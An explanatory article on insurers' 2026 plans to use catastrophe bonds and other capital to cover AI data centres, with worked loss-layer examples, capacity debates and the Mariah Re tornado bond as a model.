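# Catastrophe bonds as insurance for AI data centres

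## What insurers were reported to be planning in April 2026

Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their principal to the insured party if a specified disaster occurs. In exchange, they earn a higher yield than government or ordinary company bonds pay. Insurers have used these bonds since the mid-1990s. In the United States, they long used them mainly to pass on the cost of Florida storms and California earthquakes.

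The bonds may have a new use in insuring AI data centres. These are campuses of buildings that house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, along with power and cooling equipment. The total insured value of a large campus, which is the full cost of replacing everything covered there, can reach $20 billion to $30 billion, according to S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*. S&P expects insurers to lack the capacity to cover such sites in full. Capacity is the most that insurers and reinsurers together will agree to pay on one risk.

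In April 2026 news reports described insurers and brokers looking for hedge funds and other private investors to take on part of this risk, mainly through catastrophe bonds. By early December 2026 the trade press had not reported a catastrophe bond written for damage to data centres.

### The April report

The Financial Times published *Insurers turn to catastrophe bonds to offload data centre risks* at the start of April 2026. The Indian brokerage Motilal Oswal carried the same news on 3 April in *Insurers partner with hedge funds to mitigate AI data centre risks* (2026). *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026), from the insurance trade site ProgramBusiness, describes the plans in more detail.

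Insurers were exploring a catastrophe bond that would provide up to $1 billion of property damage cover for one data centre or a group of them. It would probably pay out only after major natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Laurent Rousseau of Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, thought it could yield at least two percentage points more than comparable government bonds. Insurers were developing separate investment vehicles for cyber incidents and business interruption (income lost while a damaged or disconnected facility cannot operate).

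The headlines somewhat overstated these plans. Business Insurance's *Insurers turn to hedge funds to help cover data center risks* (2026), a brief that credits the Financial Times, describes insurers as only "considering" the bonds. Neither it nor ProgramBusiness names a site, a date or a sponsor, meaning the insurer, reinsurer or company that a bond would protect.

A $1 billion bond would cover only 3 to 5% of the value of a campus worth $20 billion to $30 billion. It would still be a large issue for the catastrophe bond market, where all new bonds in the first quarter of 2026 totalled $6.7 billion.

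The industry also had not settled which disasters to cover. On 16 March, before the Financial Times story, Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* (2026) described early talks between fund managers, brokers and possible sponsors. They were discussing flood, earthquake, wildfire, cyber attack and severe convective storms, which are thunderstorms that bring hail and tornadoes. The list did not include hurricanes, which matters because many of the new campuses are well inland, where tornadoes are the more obvious threat.

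On an earnings call on 16 April, Dean Klisura, the chief executive of Guy Carpenter, said that all of the broker's clients wanted to insure more data centres and needed more reinsurance to do it. The "newest element", he said, was that clients were now talking about issuing catastrophe bonds for the purpose. Artemis, a trade publication that follows this market, reported the remarks in *Insurers mull leveraging third-party capital to write more data centre business* (2026). Klisura had raised the subject on an earlier call, which Artemis covered in *Securitization critical to meet data centre opportunity risk capital needs*. Securitisation means turning insured risk into securities that investors can buy.

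### How the risk travels from owner to investor

The company that owns a data centre borrows money from banks or funds to build it. If the data centre is the only collateral for the loan, a disaster that destroys it also destroys the lender's security, so lenders care a good deal about how much insurance the owner buys. The owner uses a broker to find insurers willing to take a share. Each insurer charges a price, called the premium, and agrees to pay up to a maximum amount, called the limit.

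Insurers then pass on part of the risks they have accepted by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Artemis' *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective* (2026) reports that Gianfranco Lot, the chief underwriting officer for property and casualty at the reinsurer Swiss Re, told a briefing in September 2026 that reinsurers take about 80 to 85% of the risk for the largest sites. Lot added that insurers could not offer the cover at all without reinsurers.

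Outside investors are the last to take on the risk, through insurance-linked securities (ILS). These are investments whose return depends on insured losses, and catastrophe bonds are the best-known kind. Hedge funds, institutions and other investors held a record $136 billion in ILS at the end of 2025, 18% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the broker Aon in Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026).

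Suppose a campus has a total insured value of $20 billion and its owner buys cover in two layers, or slices of the possible loss. The lower layer pays for the first $1 billion of damage. The upper layer has a limit of $2 billion and an attachment point of $1 billion, which means it starts to pay when the loss exceeds $1 billion. A layer pays the part of the loss above its attachment point, up to its limit.

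Suppose the owner pays a premium of $20 million a year for the upper layer. The insurer passes 80% of that layer to a reinsurer, which receives $16 million of the premium and owes 80% of any claim. The reinsurer sponsors a $500 million catastrophe bond, which starts to pay once the reinsurer's own losses on the campus exceed $1 billion. The losses from two tornadoes of different severity would then be divided as follows.

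| Who bears the loss | Tornado causing $1.5 billion of damage | Tornado causing $10 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the lower layer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Insurer of the upper layer | $100 million | $400 million |
| Reinsurer | $400 million | $1.1 billion |
| Bond investors | nothing | $500 million |
| Owner and lender | nothing | $7 billion |

In this arrangement the bond pays the reinsurer. The owner and the lender receive none of the money, and after the worse tornado they are still $7 billion short. The bond helps them only indirectly, if the protection makes the reinsurer willing to support a higher limit. A bond sponsored by the lender would pay the lender directly. Both versions were under discussion in the spring of 2026, when Insurance Insider ILS listed the insurers that write the main policies and the banks that finance construction as possible sponsors.

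Quercian Re 2026-1, a $150 million bond that the first-time sponsor Oak Global brought to market in 2026, uses the same terms. Its investors begin to lose principal when covered losses total $240 million, and the modelled chance of reaching that point is 4.6%, Artemis reported. Some data-centre risk already passes from insurers to reinsurers. Aon's chief executive, Greg Case, said early in 2026 that the broker had placed the first reinsurance treaty specific to data centres, which backs one insurer with up to $5 billion of capital, according to Artemis. The April plans would add a way for insurers or reinsurers to pass the risk on to the bond market.

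### Forecasts of a first bond, and the position in December 2026

Insurance Journal's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk* (23 April 2026) reported that Joe Peiser, who heads risk capital at Aon, expected the first catastrophe bond for data centres within 12 months, with the risk coming from a reinsurer's portfolio. A month earlier, Insurance Insider ILS's sources thought a first bond could come within two years, and that the talks would start with collateralised reinsurance, private contracts in which investors put up the full limit in advance.

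They also preferred a portfolio of data centres under one company to a single facility, because one storm is unlikely to wreck all of them. Richard Pennay, the chief executive of Aon Securities, called the portfolio approach "more efficient in the short term". The first bond, if one is issued, may therefore cover several data centres rather than the one giant campus that the April headlines implied.

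John Seo, a co-founder of the investment firm Fermat Capital Management, gave no date for data centre catastrophe bonds. In a webinar that Artemis covered in *'Very likely' cat bonds will be used to source risk capital*, Seo put the odds of such bonds at "better than a 50-50 chance", then later in the same talk called them "very likely". These forecasts come from interested parties, since Aon arranges such deals and Fermat invests in catastrophe bonds, but their views are useful because both firms are close to the talks.

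None of the forecasts had come true by early December 2026, but their deadlines had not yet passed. Peiser's 12 months run to April 2027, and the two years given by the Insurance Insider ILS sources run to March 2028. In September Lot said that Swiss Re had not seen many sidecars (vehicles through which investors fund a fixed share of an insurer's business) "or specific infrastructure cat bonds". In late November Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* page still described data centre catastrophe bonds as "being discussed and designed". On 1 December *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* (Willard, 2026) reported on a webinar held by the rating agency AM Best. Its headline was still about what investors could do, and pricing and concentration remained open problems.

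Some sponsors place small bonds privately without publicising them, so an unannounced deal is possible, though one close to $1 billion would be hard to miss. Some investors probably already carry data centre risk without having chosen it, because a bond that protects an insurer's whole book of commercial property may cover a few data centres among thousands of other buildings.

One existing catastrophe bond covers cloud outages, not physical damage to data centres. *Parametrix places $35m cloud outage cat bond for Hannover Re* (Wells, 2026) describes how the reinsurer Hannover Re obtained $35 million of protection in April 2026 from a bond called Cumulus Re III. The bond pays if Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud Platform suffers sustained downtime. A software fault could cause such an outage, but a tornado could flatten a data centre without causing one. The bond is also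 less than a twentieth of the size that insurers were discussing for property.

Sales of standard catastrophe bonds, which issuers place with large institutions under a US securities rule called Rule 144A, were heading for a record year in late November (Evans, 2026, *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026*), so a general lack of buyers does not explain the delay. Money also moved towards data centres in 2026 through other arrangements. In August, the Swiss insurer Zurich secured a $1 billion quota share for its data centre business, in which a reinsurer or investor takes a fixed percentage of an insurer's premiums and losses (Evans, 2026, *Zurich secures $1bn data centre quota share*). Later that month, the broker Marsh set out plans for Stratus, a $10 billion exchange meant to draw in outside capital (Evans, 2026, *Marsh to bring alternative capital into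 data centre risks*). The investment firm Euler ILS Partners had been preparing a fund since the spring.

Investors were buying catastrophe bonds, then, and insurers were finding capital for data centres. Something about putting the two together was harder.

### The case for the bonds in five premises

Seo made the boldest version of the argument, which is that catastrophe bonds will become a condition of loans for data centres. Developers are borrowing to build facilities worth $20 billion to $30 billion in the tornado-prone middle of the United States, with the facility as the sole collateral. One tornado could destroy that collateral, so lenders will want more protection than anyone outside the capital markets can supply. The conclusion depends on five premises, each of which could be wrong independently of the others.

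1. **Insurance falls short of need.** Lot said in September that the financiers of data centres would like to insure more and that "there's just not enough insurance capacity out there". How large the gap is depends on what lenders need. Cover for the full replacement value is one target. The probable maximum loss, the largest loss that a stated severe but plausible event would cause, is usually a much lower one.

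2. **A workable trigger can be written.** The trigger is the condition in the contract that decides whether, and how much, a bond pays its sponsor. The sources of Insurance Insider ILS expected a first bond to use a parametric trigger, which depends on a physical measurement such as the shaking of the ground. Such a bond can pay quickly, but it can also pay nothing while the sponsor faces a heavy loss.

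3. **The loss can be estimated.** Investors cannot price a bond without some idea of how often it will cost them their principal. One fund manager looked at reinsuring data centres at the start of 2026 and declined, according to Insurance Insider ILS, because of doubts about modelling and valuing what was inside them.

4. **Investors gain at a price sponsors will pay.** The yield has to reward investors for a concentrated and unfamiliar risk, and the sponsor has to find the bond worth buying when it could go to a reinsurer instead. Lot called data centres an opportunity for outside capital, with the proviso that the arrangement must be effective "in terms of the economics".

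5. **The bond covers what lenders fear.** ProgramBusiness listed lenders' worries as fire, flood, the loss of expensive chips, construction risks, cancelled projects and failures of power or water supply. A bond for earthquakes and hurricanes would answer only a part of that list. It could find willing investors, pay exactly as designed and still leave a lender exposed to the events most likely to stop a borrower from repaying.

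## Whether insurers can cover the full value of a large data centre

Insurers and brokers disagreed in the summer of 2026 about whether the market had enough capacity to insure large data centres. In June Kelly Kinzer, the global head of construction and surety at Zurich, told Bloomberg that "there simply is not enough insurance capacity in the marketplace today", in an interview carried by the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026). A month later Alastair Swift, a senior executive at the broker Willis, said that "the capacity is there", in a statement published in Insurance Edge's *Willis Calls For Rethink on Data Center Cover* (2026). Much of the conflict arises because they wanted to insure losses of different sizes.

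### Insured value, probable maximum loss and capacity

The total insured value of a campus depends on what the policy covers. Construction policies tend to leave out the servers and AI chips, which are the most valuable components, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026). Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) puts the construction cost of a single large site at more than $20 billion, and estimates that the total can double once the chips and other technology are installed. *Time to build* (2026), from the reinsurer's research arm, Swiss Re Institute, values some campuses at up to $50 billion, including chips.

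Insurers seldom expect to pay the total insured value, because few events could destroy a whole campus. They instead estimate the probable maximum loss by picking an event, such as a fire that the sprinklers fail to stop, and working out how far the damage would spread. Zurich uses the term "estimated maximum loss" in much the same way. The estimate is lower when the buildings are farther apart. David Hayhow of the broker Lockton said in Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* (February 2026) that a $10 billion data centre with several separate buildings could have a true exposure as low as $3 billion. The order of construction also affects the estimate, since the buildings do not all reach their full value at once.

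Swiss Re Institute argues that insurers and reinsurers have capital available, but will commit it only if they can estimate the risk, limit how much they insure in one area and cap their worst loss. The amount of cover available can therefore grow without new capital when an engineer's survey reassures an underwriter, who decides which risks an insurer accepts.

Suppose a campus has four buildings worth $5 billion each, for a total insured value of $20 billion. The buildings are far enough apart that a fire would not spread between them, so the worst plausible fire destroys one building and costs $5 billion. A tornado can cross the open ground, and the worst plausible one destroys two buildings and costs $10 billion. The lender wants cover for all four buildings.

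The table shows how much of each loss would go unpaid under three insurance limits: the $5 billion that Aon's data centre programme offers, the $8.5 billion provided by the largest set of policies reported for one data centre client, and the $15 billion that Willis believes the market could provide. The figures exclude lost income and any part of the loss that the owner has agreed to bear.

| Loss | Cost | Unpaid with a $5 billion limit | Unpaid with an $8.5 billion limit | Unpaid with a $15 billion limit |
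|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys one building | $5 billion | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Tornado destroys two buildings | $10 billion | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | nothing |
| All four buildings destroyed | $20 billion | $15 billion | $11.5 billion | $5 billion |

All of these limits are high enough for an owner who is concerned only about the fire, but they are at least $5 billion too low for a lender who wants all four buildings covered.

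A probable maximum loss is of little use unless the person quoting it also names the event it assumes. Swiss Re points out that estimates for man-made events, such as fires, typically assume damage to one building or part of one, while a tornado and its debris can hit several separate buildings on the same campus. If an owner bought $5 billion of cover based on the fire estimate, a tornado that caused $10 billion of damage, however unlikely, would leave them $5 billion short.

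### The case that cover falls short

No single insurer comes close to covering a campus of this size. S&P Global understands that some large commercial insurers now offer limits in the "low single-digit billions" for one data centre. Covering the example campus in full would take ten insurers at $2 billion each, and most offer less. S&P says the largest bridges and tunnels can require limits of $5 billion to $10 billion. It expects the gap in data centre cover to persist, with owners bearing some or all of the risk of lost income and damaged computer equipment.

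Adding more insurers does not alone solve the problem, because many of them rely on the same reinsurers. At a briefing in September, Gianfranco Lot of Swiss Re put reinsurers' share at 80 to 85%, so if the tornado in the example cost insurers $10 billion, reinsurers would owe $8 billion or more of it. Lot said this concentration "already exists in reinsurers' portfolios", Artemis reported. An eleventh insurer adds little unless a reinsurer agrees to back it, and some reinsurers are reluctant. One senior source told Insurance Insider that reinsurers wanted "way more data" on how data centres perform.

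The sites have also grown faster than the market that insures them. The average data centre project that Zurich insured was worth about $150 million five years ago and $3 billion in 2026, according to Zurich North America's *Data center risks right now* (2026). Sources told Insurance Insider that five years ago a "large" data centre meant one worth about $1 billion, and that it now means one worth closer to $22 billion. One or two insurers used to be enough to cover a whole project.

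However, the largest data centres are a small part of the business. Zurich insured more than 500 data centre projects over five years, with a combined value of over $350 billion, according to Zurich North America's *Zurich shares firsthand insights in 'Data center risks right now'* (2026). The average project was worth roughly $700 million, which the market can easily cover. Kinzer's complaint about capacity concerned projects "at the upper end of size".

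### What lenders require, and why

The demand for full cover comes largely from lenders, who increasingly make insurance for the full replacement value a condition of the loan (Rosanes, 2026, *Aon expands data centre insurance programme to US$5bn amid capacity crunch*). Swiss Re found that financing institutions want limits equal to the full cost of construction, even though the probable maximum loss is much lower. It added that insurers and reinsurers could support only "a fraction of this limit at competitive rates".

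Construction policies used to include loss limits, which cap the insurer's payment below the full value of the project. Carrier Management reported that these caps disappeared as private credit funds, which are investment funds that lend in place of banks, moved into data centres. Kinzer attributed the change to private credit and said owners were expected to buy "full limits".

*From insurability to bankability* (Mtika, 2026) gives a plausible reason why lenders ask for more cover than insurers think necessary. It says that few infrastructure funds and private credit lenders employ engineers who could check an insurer's estimate of the worst loss. If an insurer tells such a lender that no plausible event could destroy more than two of the four buildings, the lender cannot tell whether that is right. Insisting on cover for all four is the cautious response, particularly since the borrower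 pays the premium. Mtika works for Zurich's risk engineering business, which has an interest in this explanation because it sells the engineering advice that would reassure these lenders.

The requirement can stop a project. Mtika cites reports, including some in the Financial Times, that lenders had begun to step back from data centres because of insufficient insurance. In Artemis' *Digital infrastructure expansion requires push in ILS and ART solutions*, Aon says the amount of insurance available now affects loan terms and whether a project can get a loan at all. Aon sells ways to fill the gap, and it gave no count of projects that had failed for lack of insurance.

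Insuring a data centre for its full replacement value takes more cover than protecting the loan. Suppose the lender advanced $14 billion against the example campus, and the owner bought $8.5 billion of cover. After the tornado, the two surviving buildings and the insurance money would together be worth $18.5 billion, which is $4.5 billion more than the debt. If all four buildings were lost, the lender would be short by $5.5 billion, about half the owner's shortfall of $11.5 billion.

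That calculation assumes that the surviving buildings keep their value, but they may not. Buildings on a campus often share power and cooling equipment, and Swiss Re Institute warns that a single event can halt operations across a whole site. Two intact buildings without electricity would produce no income to repay the loan. This gives lenders some reason to want more cover than the physical damage alone would suggest, though it is mostly an argument for insuring lost income.

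### Willis's case for buying less

*Willis urges data centre sector to rethink insurance buying* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reported on 27 July that Willis had urged owners, developers and investors to stop seeking the largest limit they could get. Willis put the capacity available for a large data centre at up to $15 billion "if necessary", but warned that many organisations might be buying more than their exposure warranted because nobody had worked out what that exposure was. Two days later the trade magazine Risk & Insurance made the point more bluntly in its headline, *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance* (2026).

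Willis recommends estimating the losses that could realistically happen at a site, then choosing an insurance limit to match. It also recommends that owners spend on reducing those losses, through measures such as flood protection, stronger defences against wind and earthquakes, and designs that slow a wildfire. Willis argues that these measures can reduce risk more effectively than a higher limit, and that they continue to work when the insurance market becomes less favourable to owners. Willis reported that clients who took this approach had cut their limits where the analysis showed less exposure. Some had also obtained better S&P ratings and more favourable terms for later projects.

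The better loan terms matter most here. If some lenders accept a lower limit after seeing a convincing analysis, then lenders demand full cover partly because they lack such an analysis, and engineers can produce one more cheaply than insurers can provide another $10 billion of cover.

Insurers support much of this argument. In Zurich North America's report, Kinzer said that owners often do not need full-value cover and may have better ways to manage the risk, because many campuses are so spread out that a total loss is improbable. Swiss Re Institute notes that insurers of petrochemical plants, power stations and offshore energy have long based limits on probable maximum loss, and it wants lenders to AI infrastructure to accept the same practice. Losses so far have also been far smaller than the full values of large sites. Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure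 risks* (2026) puts major fire and natural catastrophe losses at data centres in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

That record offers limited reassurance because most of it comes from smaller and simpler buildings. Swiss Re observed in March that only a few of the new giant campuses were fully operational. A fire that cost $300 million in an older data centre might cost several times as much in a hall full of AI chips.

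The $15 billion figure deserves some caution because Willis's announcement did not break it down by insurer or give a price, and nobody has reported a data centre policy of that size. The announcement also did not say how many clients had bought too much cover. Willis sells the analysis it recommends, but its advice to buy less cover is not an obvious sales pitch, because brokers usually earn more when clients buy more.

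### Whether the two sides disagree about the facts

Insurers mostly do not cover the full value of a large data centre. Kinzer said in an April report that the market could not insure the largest projects to full value, and that full-value cover was often unnecessary. Swiss Re has also taken both positions. Lot, of Swiss Re, said there was not enough capacity to provide the cover financiers wanted, while the company's research arm argued that financiers should seek something other than full-value cover.

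*Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured. This is also compatible with Willis's estimate of $15 billion. S&P gives $30 billion as the upper end of values at one location, so $15 billion of cover would leave half of such a campus uninsured.

One remaining disagreement is about price. Willis described how much cover the market could provide if necessary, while Swiss Re described how much it could provide at competitive rates. The last few billion dollars of cover may be available only at a premium that no developer would pay, in which case it is debatable whether they count as capacity.

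Insurers that could provide an estimated $15 billion of cover for one large site may not be able to do the same for many sites at once. Texas and Virginia account for over 40% of existing and planned US data centre capacity, by Swiss Re Institute's count, and developers are putting sites within 10 to 20 miles of each other. A reinsurer that has committed $1 billion to one campus may refuse to commit another $1 billion to a neighbouring one, because one storm could hit both. Insurers also have trouble tracking how much they have already committed, because owners sometimes insure a site's buildings, equipment and power plant under separate programmes, and the same insurer can be part of several.

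Insurers and lenders could also disagree about the probable maximum loss. If they agree on the loss of one building and a tornado destroys two, the owner will be underinsured. Willis's advice to buy less cover would worsen the shortfall if the owner had lowered the limit based on the fire estimate alone.

On balance, insurance falls short of full replacement value at the largest sites, but it is unproven that it falls short of probable maximum loss. If Willis's figure is accurate, insurance would cover the worst plausible event in the example with $5 billion to spare.

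### How insurers assembled larger limits

Brokers reach these sums by stacking layers of insurance into a tower, above a first slice of loss that the owner bears. Several insurers share each layer, and a lead insurer usually proposes the wording, the price and how claims will work. On a $5 billion tower, for instance, one insurer might take 10% of the first $1 billion and 20% of the top $2 billion, for a maximum payment of $500 million.

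Insurance towers for construction projects usually topped out at $3 billion to $4 billion, Edward Samengo-Turner of the insurance group The Fidelis Partnership told Insurance Insider. Brokers exceeded that limit by bringing in insurers that do not normally cover construction. They also set up standing programmes, in which a panel of insurers agrees in advance to cover data centres on common terms, so brokers do not have to arrange cover from scratch for each client.

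| Programme | Earlier limit | Latest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aon's Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program | $2.5 billion (February 2026) | $5 billion (July 2026) |
| Marsh's Nimbus | €1 billion (2025) | $2.7 billion (2026) |
| Willis with Zurich | new in April 2026 | more than $3 billion |
| FM Intellium | not reported | up to $5 billion |

Aon's programme stood at $3.5 billion in April, before it grew to $5 billion (Recamara, 2026, *Zurich warns data centre boom is straining insurance market*). It now covers physical damage and delays during construction, then damage and lost income once the site is running. A panel of insurers from Lloyd's of London and elsewhere backs it (Tarre, 2026, *Aon expands data centre insurance cover to USD $5 billion*). Willis had secured more than $3 billion of cover for its largest clients by January (Recamara, *Willis launches new eight-point framework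 to target systemic risk*), and it launched a product with Zurich on 9 April (Tiwari, 2026, *Willis launches data centre product backed by Zurich*). Aon and Willis are brokers, whereas FM is an insurer and reached its limit by buying reinsurance.

The latest limits in the table add up to about $15.7 billion, close to Willis's estimate of the whole market, though the match may be a coincidence. The sum is a poor guide to what one owner could buy, because the same insurer can be on more than one panel and will not necessarily pay out its maximum on each, and many insurers share the same reinsurers. On the other hand, a broker can add insurers from outside its programme for a particular client.

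The towers that brokers have placed are better evidence. In 2025, Marsh, Alliant and RT Specialty arranged a tower of more than $2 billion for Meta. Early in 2026, Aon placed one of up to $8.5 billion for an unnamed client, according to Insurance Insider. Reported limits for a single client therefore roughly quadrupled in about a year. The $8.5 billion is not necessarily the most insurers can cover, but it is less than half the value of the example campus.

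A large insurance tower can be slow to pay. The law firm Bracewell warns in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026) that after a major loss the owner has to claim under several policies, which may have different wordings. A lender that has counted the whole $8.5 billion as protection might have to wait while the insurers argue about how much each of them owes.

### Premium and investment forecasts

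Insurers have a strong incentive to find more capacity. Aon estimates that data centres worldwide will generate $10.6 billion in premiums in 2026 and $24.2 billion in 2030. S&P Global estimates about $10 billion for 2026 and compares this with roughly $5 billion a year for all aviation insurance.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade vary widely. Swiss Re Institute expects $91 billion in total from 2026 to 2030, with a range of $80 billion to $105 billion depending on how fast construction goes. More than half would come from property insurance, and the estimate excludes cyber cover. The same publication puts Aon's forecast at about $85 billion and that of Howden, another broker, at only $26 billion for 2024 to 2030. (The $200 billion in Artemis' *Swiss Re sees $200bn premium in data centres, renewables by 2030* includes renewable energy.)

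Insurance Insider and others also attribute to Aon a much larger figure of $134 billion for 2026 to 2030. That averages nearly $27 billion a year, more than Aon expects in 2030 alone. Steady growth from $10.6 billion in 2026 to $24.2 billion in 2030 would total about $84 billion over the five years. The $134 billion figure must therefore cover something broader or assume faster growth, so it isn't directly comparable with the annual figures.

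All of these forecasts depend on the data centres being built. The five largest US cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, were on course to invest more than $800 billion in AI in 2026, according to Swiss Re Institute. In March, Swiss Re had put their capital spending at a little over $600 billion. The consultancy McKinsey projects total investment in data centres of about $7 trillion by 2030, and Aon projects between $5 trillion and $10 trillion. Close to 40% of the projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay, and in April builders had not yet started on more than 60% of those scheduled for 2027. Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of the insurer Chubb, warned against being "overly breathless" about the opportunity, citing shortages of labour and affordable energy.

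Even optimistic forecasts of premiums are small compared with the possible losses. The tornado in the example would cost $10 billion, nearly as much as all the world's data centres are expected to pay in premiums for all types of cover in 2026. Insurers can survive such a loss because they also collect premiums on houses, cars and factories. But its size explains why they limit how much they will risk on one campus, and why they would like outside investors to take some of that risk.

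### Captives and guarantees

Large technology companies can also bear the shortfall themselves. Many do so through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which pays the parent's claims and can buy reinsurance for some of the losses. In years without a disaster, the premiums stay in the group. A captive typically covers the first part of a loss, since small losses are frequent enough to predict, but it can also cover a share of the loss above that where outside insurers charge too much.

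Swiss Re Institute stresses that a captive does not bring in outside money unless it buys protection from reinsurers or investors. If a hyperscaler's captive covered the $1.5 billion that the $8.5 billion tower left unpaid after the tornado, the loss would still fall on the hyperscaler. That loss would be painful but affordable for a company that invests more than $100 billion a year. Mtika reports that leading hyperscalers increasingly accept partial insurance for this reason, and have engineers who can judge the risk they are keeping. S&P Global expects them to keep using captives for much of their exposure, partly because income lost to downtime is so hard to insure. Rachel Turk, chief of market performance at Lloyd's, worries that if insurers move too slowly, these risks will go to captives for good, or to mutual insurers that the technology companies own jointly.

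A developer whose only large asset is the data centre cannot rely on a captive, because the captive would have nothing to pay claims with after the data centre was destroyed. Some developers instead get a guarantee from a financially stronger company. Swiss Re Institute reports that recent loans for very large data centres have relied on such guarantees to cover losses above the insurance limit. Meta, Google and Nvidia have been among the guarantors. The lender then depends more on the guarantor's finances than on the insurance tower.

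The shortage is therefore most serious for developers who have no such guarantor and borrow from funds without in-house engineers. John Seo's argument for catastrophe bonds involves a similar borrower, one whose data centre is the lender's only collateral.

If that borrower had an $8.5 billion tower, the $1 billion bond that insurers discussed in April would fill less than a tenth of the $11.5 billion gap to full value, but two-thirds of the $1.5 billion gap left by the tornado. Swiss Re Institute expects catastrophe bonds to be used in roughly this way, adding capacity to the upper layers of towers exposed to earthquakes, windstorms and floods. If Willis is right that the market can already provide $15 billion, there would be no tornado gap, and a bond would have to compete with ordinary insurance on price.

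## How a catastrophe bond for a data centre would work

A catastrophe bond works much like reinsurance for its sponsor, who pays every year and receives money if a large enough disaster happens. A reinsurer finds that money after the disaster, whereas investors in a catastrophe bond hand over the full amount at the start. It stays in an account until such a disaster happens or the bond ends.

### The Mariah Re tornado bond

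A 2010 bond is a good model because it covered tornadoes, the obvious natural threat to many inland data centres. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's introduction to the market, *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018), describes the bond's cash flows from start to finish.

The sponsor was American Family Mutual, a US insurer that wanted $100 million of protection against tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. A separate company, Mariah Re Ltd., sold the bonds to investors for $100 million and signed a contract to protect American Family. Mariah Re was a special-purpose vehicle (or special-purpose insurer), a company that exists only to hold the investors' money and carry out one such contract.

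Mariah Re put the $100 million in a money market fund that invests in short-term US government debt. This was the collateral, the money set aside to pay American Family's claim. American Family paid a premium of $6.25 million a year, which Mariah Re passed on to the investors along with the fund's earnings. The investors' spread was therefore 6.25%. If American Family had had no claim, the investors would have got their $100 million back at maturity, three years after they bought the bonds.

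There were 983 tornadoes in April and May 2011 alone. The bond paid according to the whole insurance industry's losses, which the modelling firm AIR Worldwide calculated using a formula in the contract. Investors lost a dollar for every dollar of those losses between $825 million and $925 million. By the end of October AIR's figure was $836.6 million, and the investors faced a loss of $11.6 million. In late November AIR reclassified a Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". The formula gave more weight to losses in metropolitan areas, so the total rose to $954.6 million and American Family received the full $100 million.

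Reclassifying one storm cost investors $88.4 million. The bond covered a narrow layer of losses above a much larger amount, so a modest upward revision to the total could turn a small loss for investors into a complete one.

### The same steps for a $1 billion data centre bond

Suppose an insurer has agreed to pay for the part of any natural disaster damage to a campus that falls between $3 billion and $4 billion, and wants to pass on that whole layer through a three-year bond. The steps would be the same if a reinsurer sponsored the bond.

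1. The sponsor arranges for a special-purpose vehicle, often in Bermuda or Ireland. A modelling firm estimates how likely the bond is to lose money.
2. A broker offers the bonds to investors with a range of possible spreads, then raises or lowers the range according to demand.
3. Investors pay $1 billion to the vehicle, which puts the money in a Treasury money market fund and signs the reinsurance contract with the sponsor.
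4. The sponsor pays the spread to the vehicle, which passes it on to investors with the fund's earnings.
5. If a disaster causes more than $3 billion of damage, the vehicle takes the amount it owes out of the fund and pays the sponsor. The investors' principal falls by the same amount.
6. At maturity the vehicle returns whatever principal is left.

The table below shows the totals over three years, assuming a spread of 2% and a fund that earns 3% a year. In the second and third columns, a tornado strikes at the end of the second year and the vehicle pays immediately, so investors earn nothing in the third year on the principal they have lost.

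| | No disaster | Tornado causing $3.4 billion of damage | Tornado causing $5 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread paid to investors | $60 million | $52 million | $40 million |
| Fund earnings paid to investors | $90 million | $78 million | $60 million |
| Principal returned to investors | $1 billion | $600 million | nothing |
| Paid to the sponsor | nothing | $400 million | $1 billion |

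Investors can never lose more than they put in, and the sponsor cannot receive more than $1 billion, however bad the tornado. In practice, payment takes longer than the table assumes. If a disaster strikes shortly before maturity, the terms usually let the vehicle keep some of the principal until the parties know how much it owes the sponsor.

The buildings on the example campus from the previous section are worth $5 billion each, so a tornado that destroyed just one of them would use up the whole layer. Investors would suffer a partial loss only if the damage fell between $3 billion and $4 billion, perhaps because the storm tore off a roof and soaked the equipment in one part of a building. When a bond covers a single site with buildings this valuable, investors would usually lose either all of their principal or none of it.

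### What full collateral protects against

A reinsurer can promise to pay out more in total than it holds in capital. It might have $10 billion of capital and promise up to $1 billion on each of 20 campuses, expecting that disasters will never hit more than a few of them in the same year. This makes reinsurance cheaper to provide, but the buyer depends on the reinsurer surviving a bad year. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted eight insurers in 1992, and the losses from that storm led the industry to create catastrophe bonds.

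A catastrophe bond replaces a reinsurer's promise to pay with cash, so the sponsor does not depend on the finances of the hedge funds that bought the bond. This would matter for data centres because many of their insurance policies already depend on the same reinsurers. A bond also fixes the price of cover for several years, whereas most reinsurance contracts last one year, as the Chicago Fed notes. The drawback is that the investors' $1 billion can back only this one contract, and they have to be paid for tying it up.

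The cash is only as safe as the vehicle's investments. Before 2008, many vehicles bought riskier securities than Treasury bills and relied on a bank to make up any fall in the securities' value under a contract called a total return swap. The bank typically took the income from the securities and in return promised a set rate of interest and the full value of the principal.

Lehman Brothers had provided this guarantee for four catastrophe bonds when it went bankrupt in September 2008. Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* identifies them as Ajax Re, Carillon, Newton Re and Willow Re. Insurance Insider ILS put them at about 4% of a $13.5 billion market, or roughly $540 million, while Insurance Times gave a total of about $750 million. Insurance Times also reported that some of the collateral was thought to be in mortgage-related debt, worth considerably less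 than its face value. If a hurricane had struck, there would not have been enough money to pay the sponsors in full.

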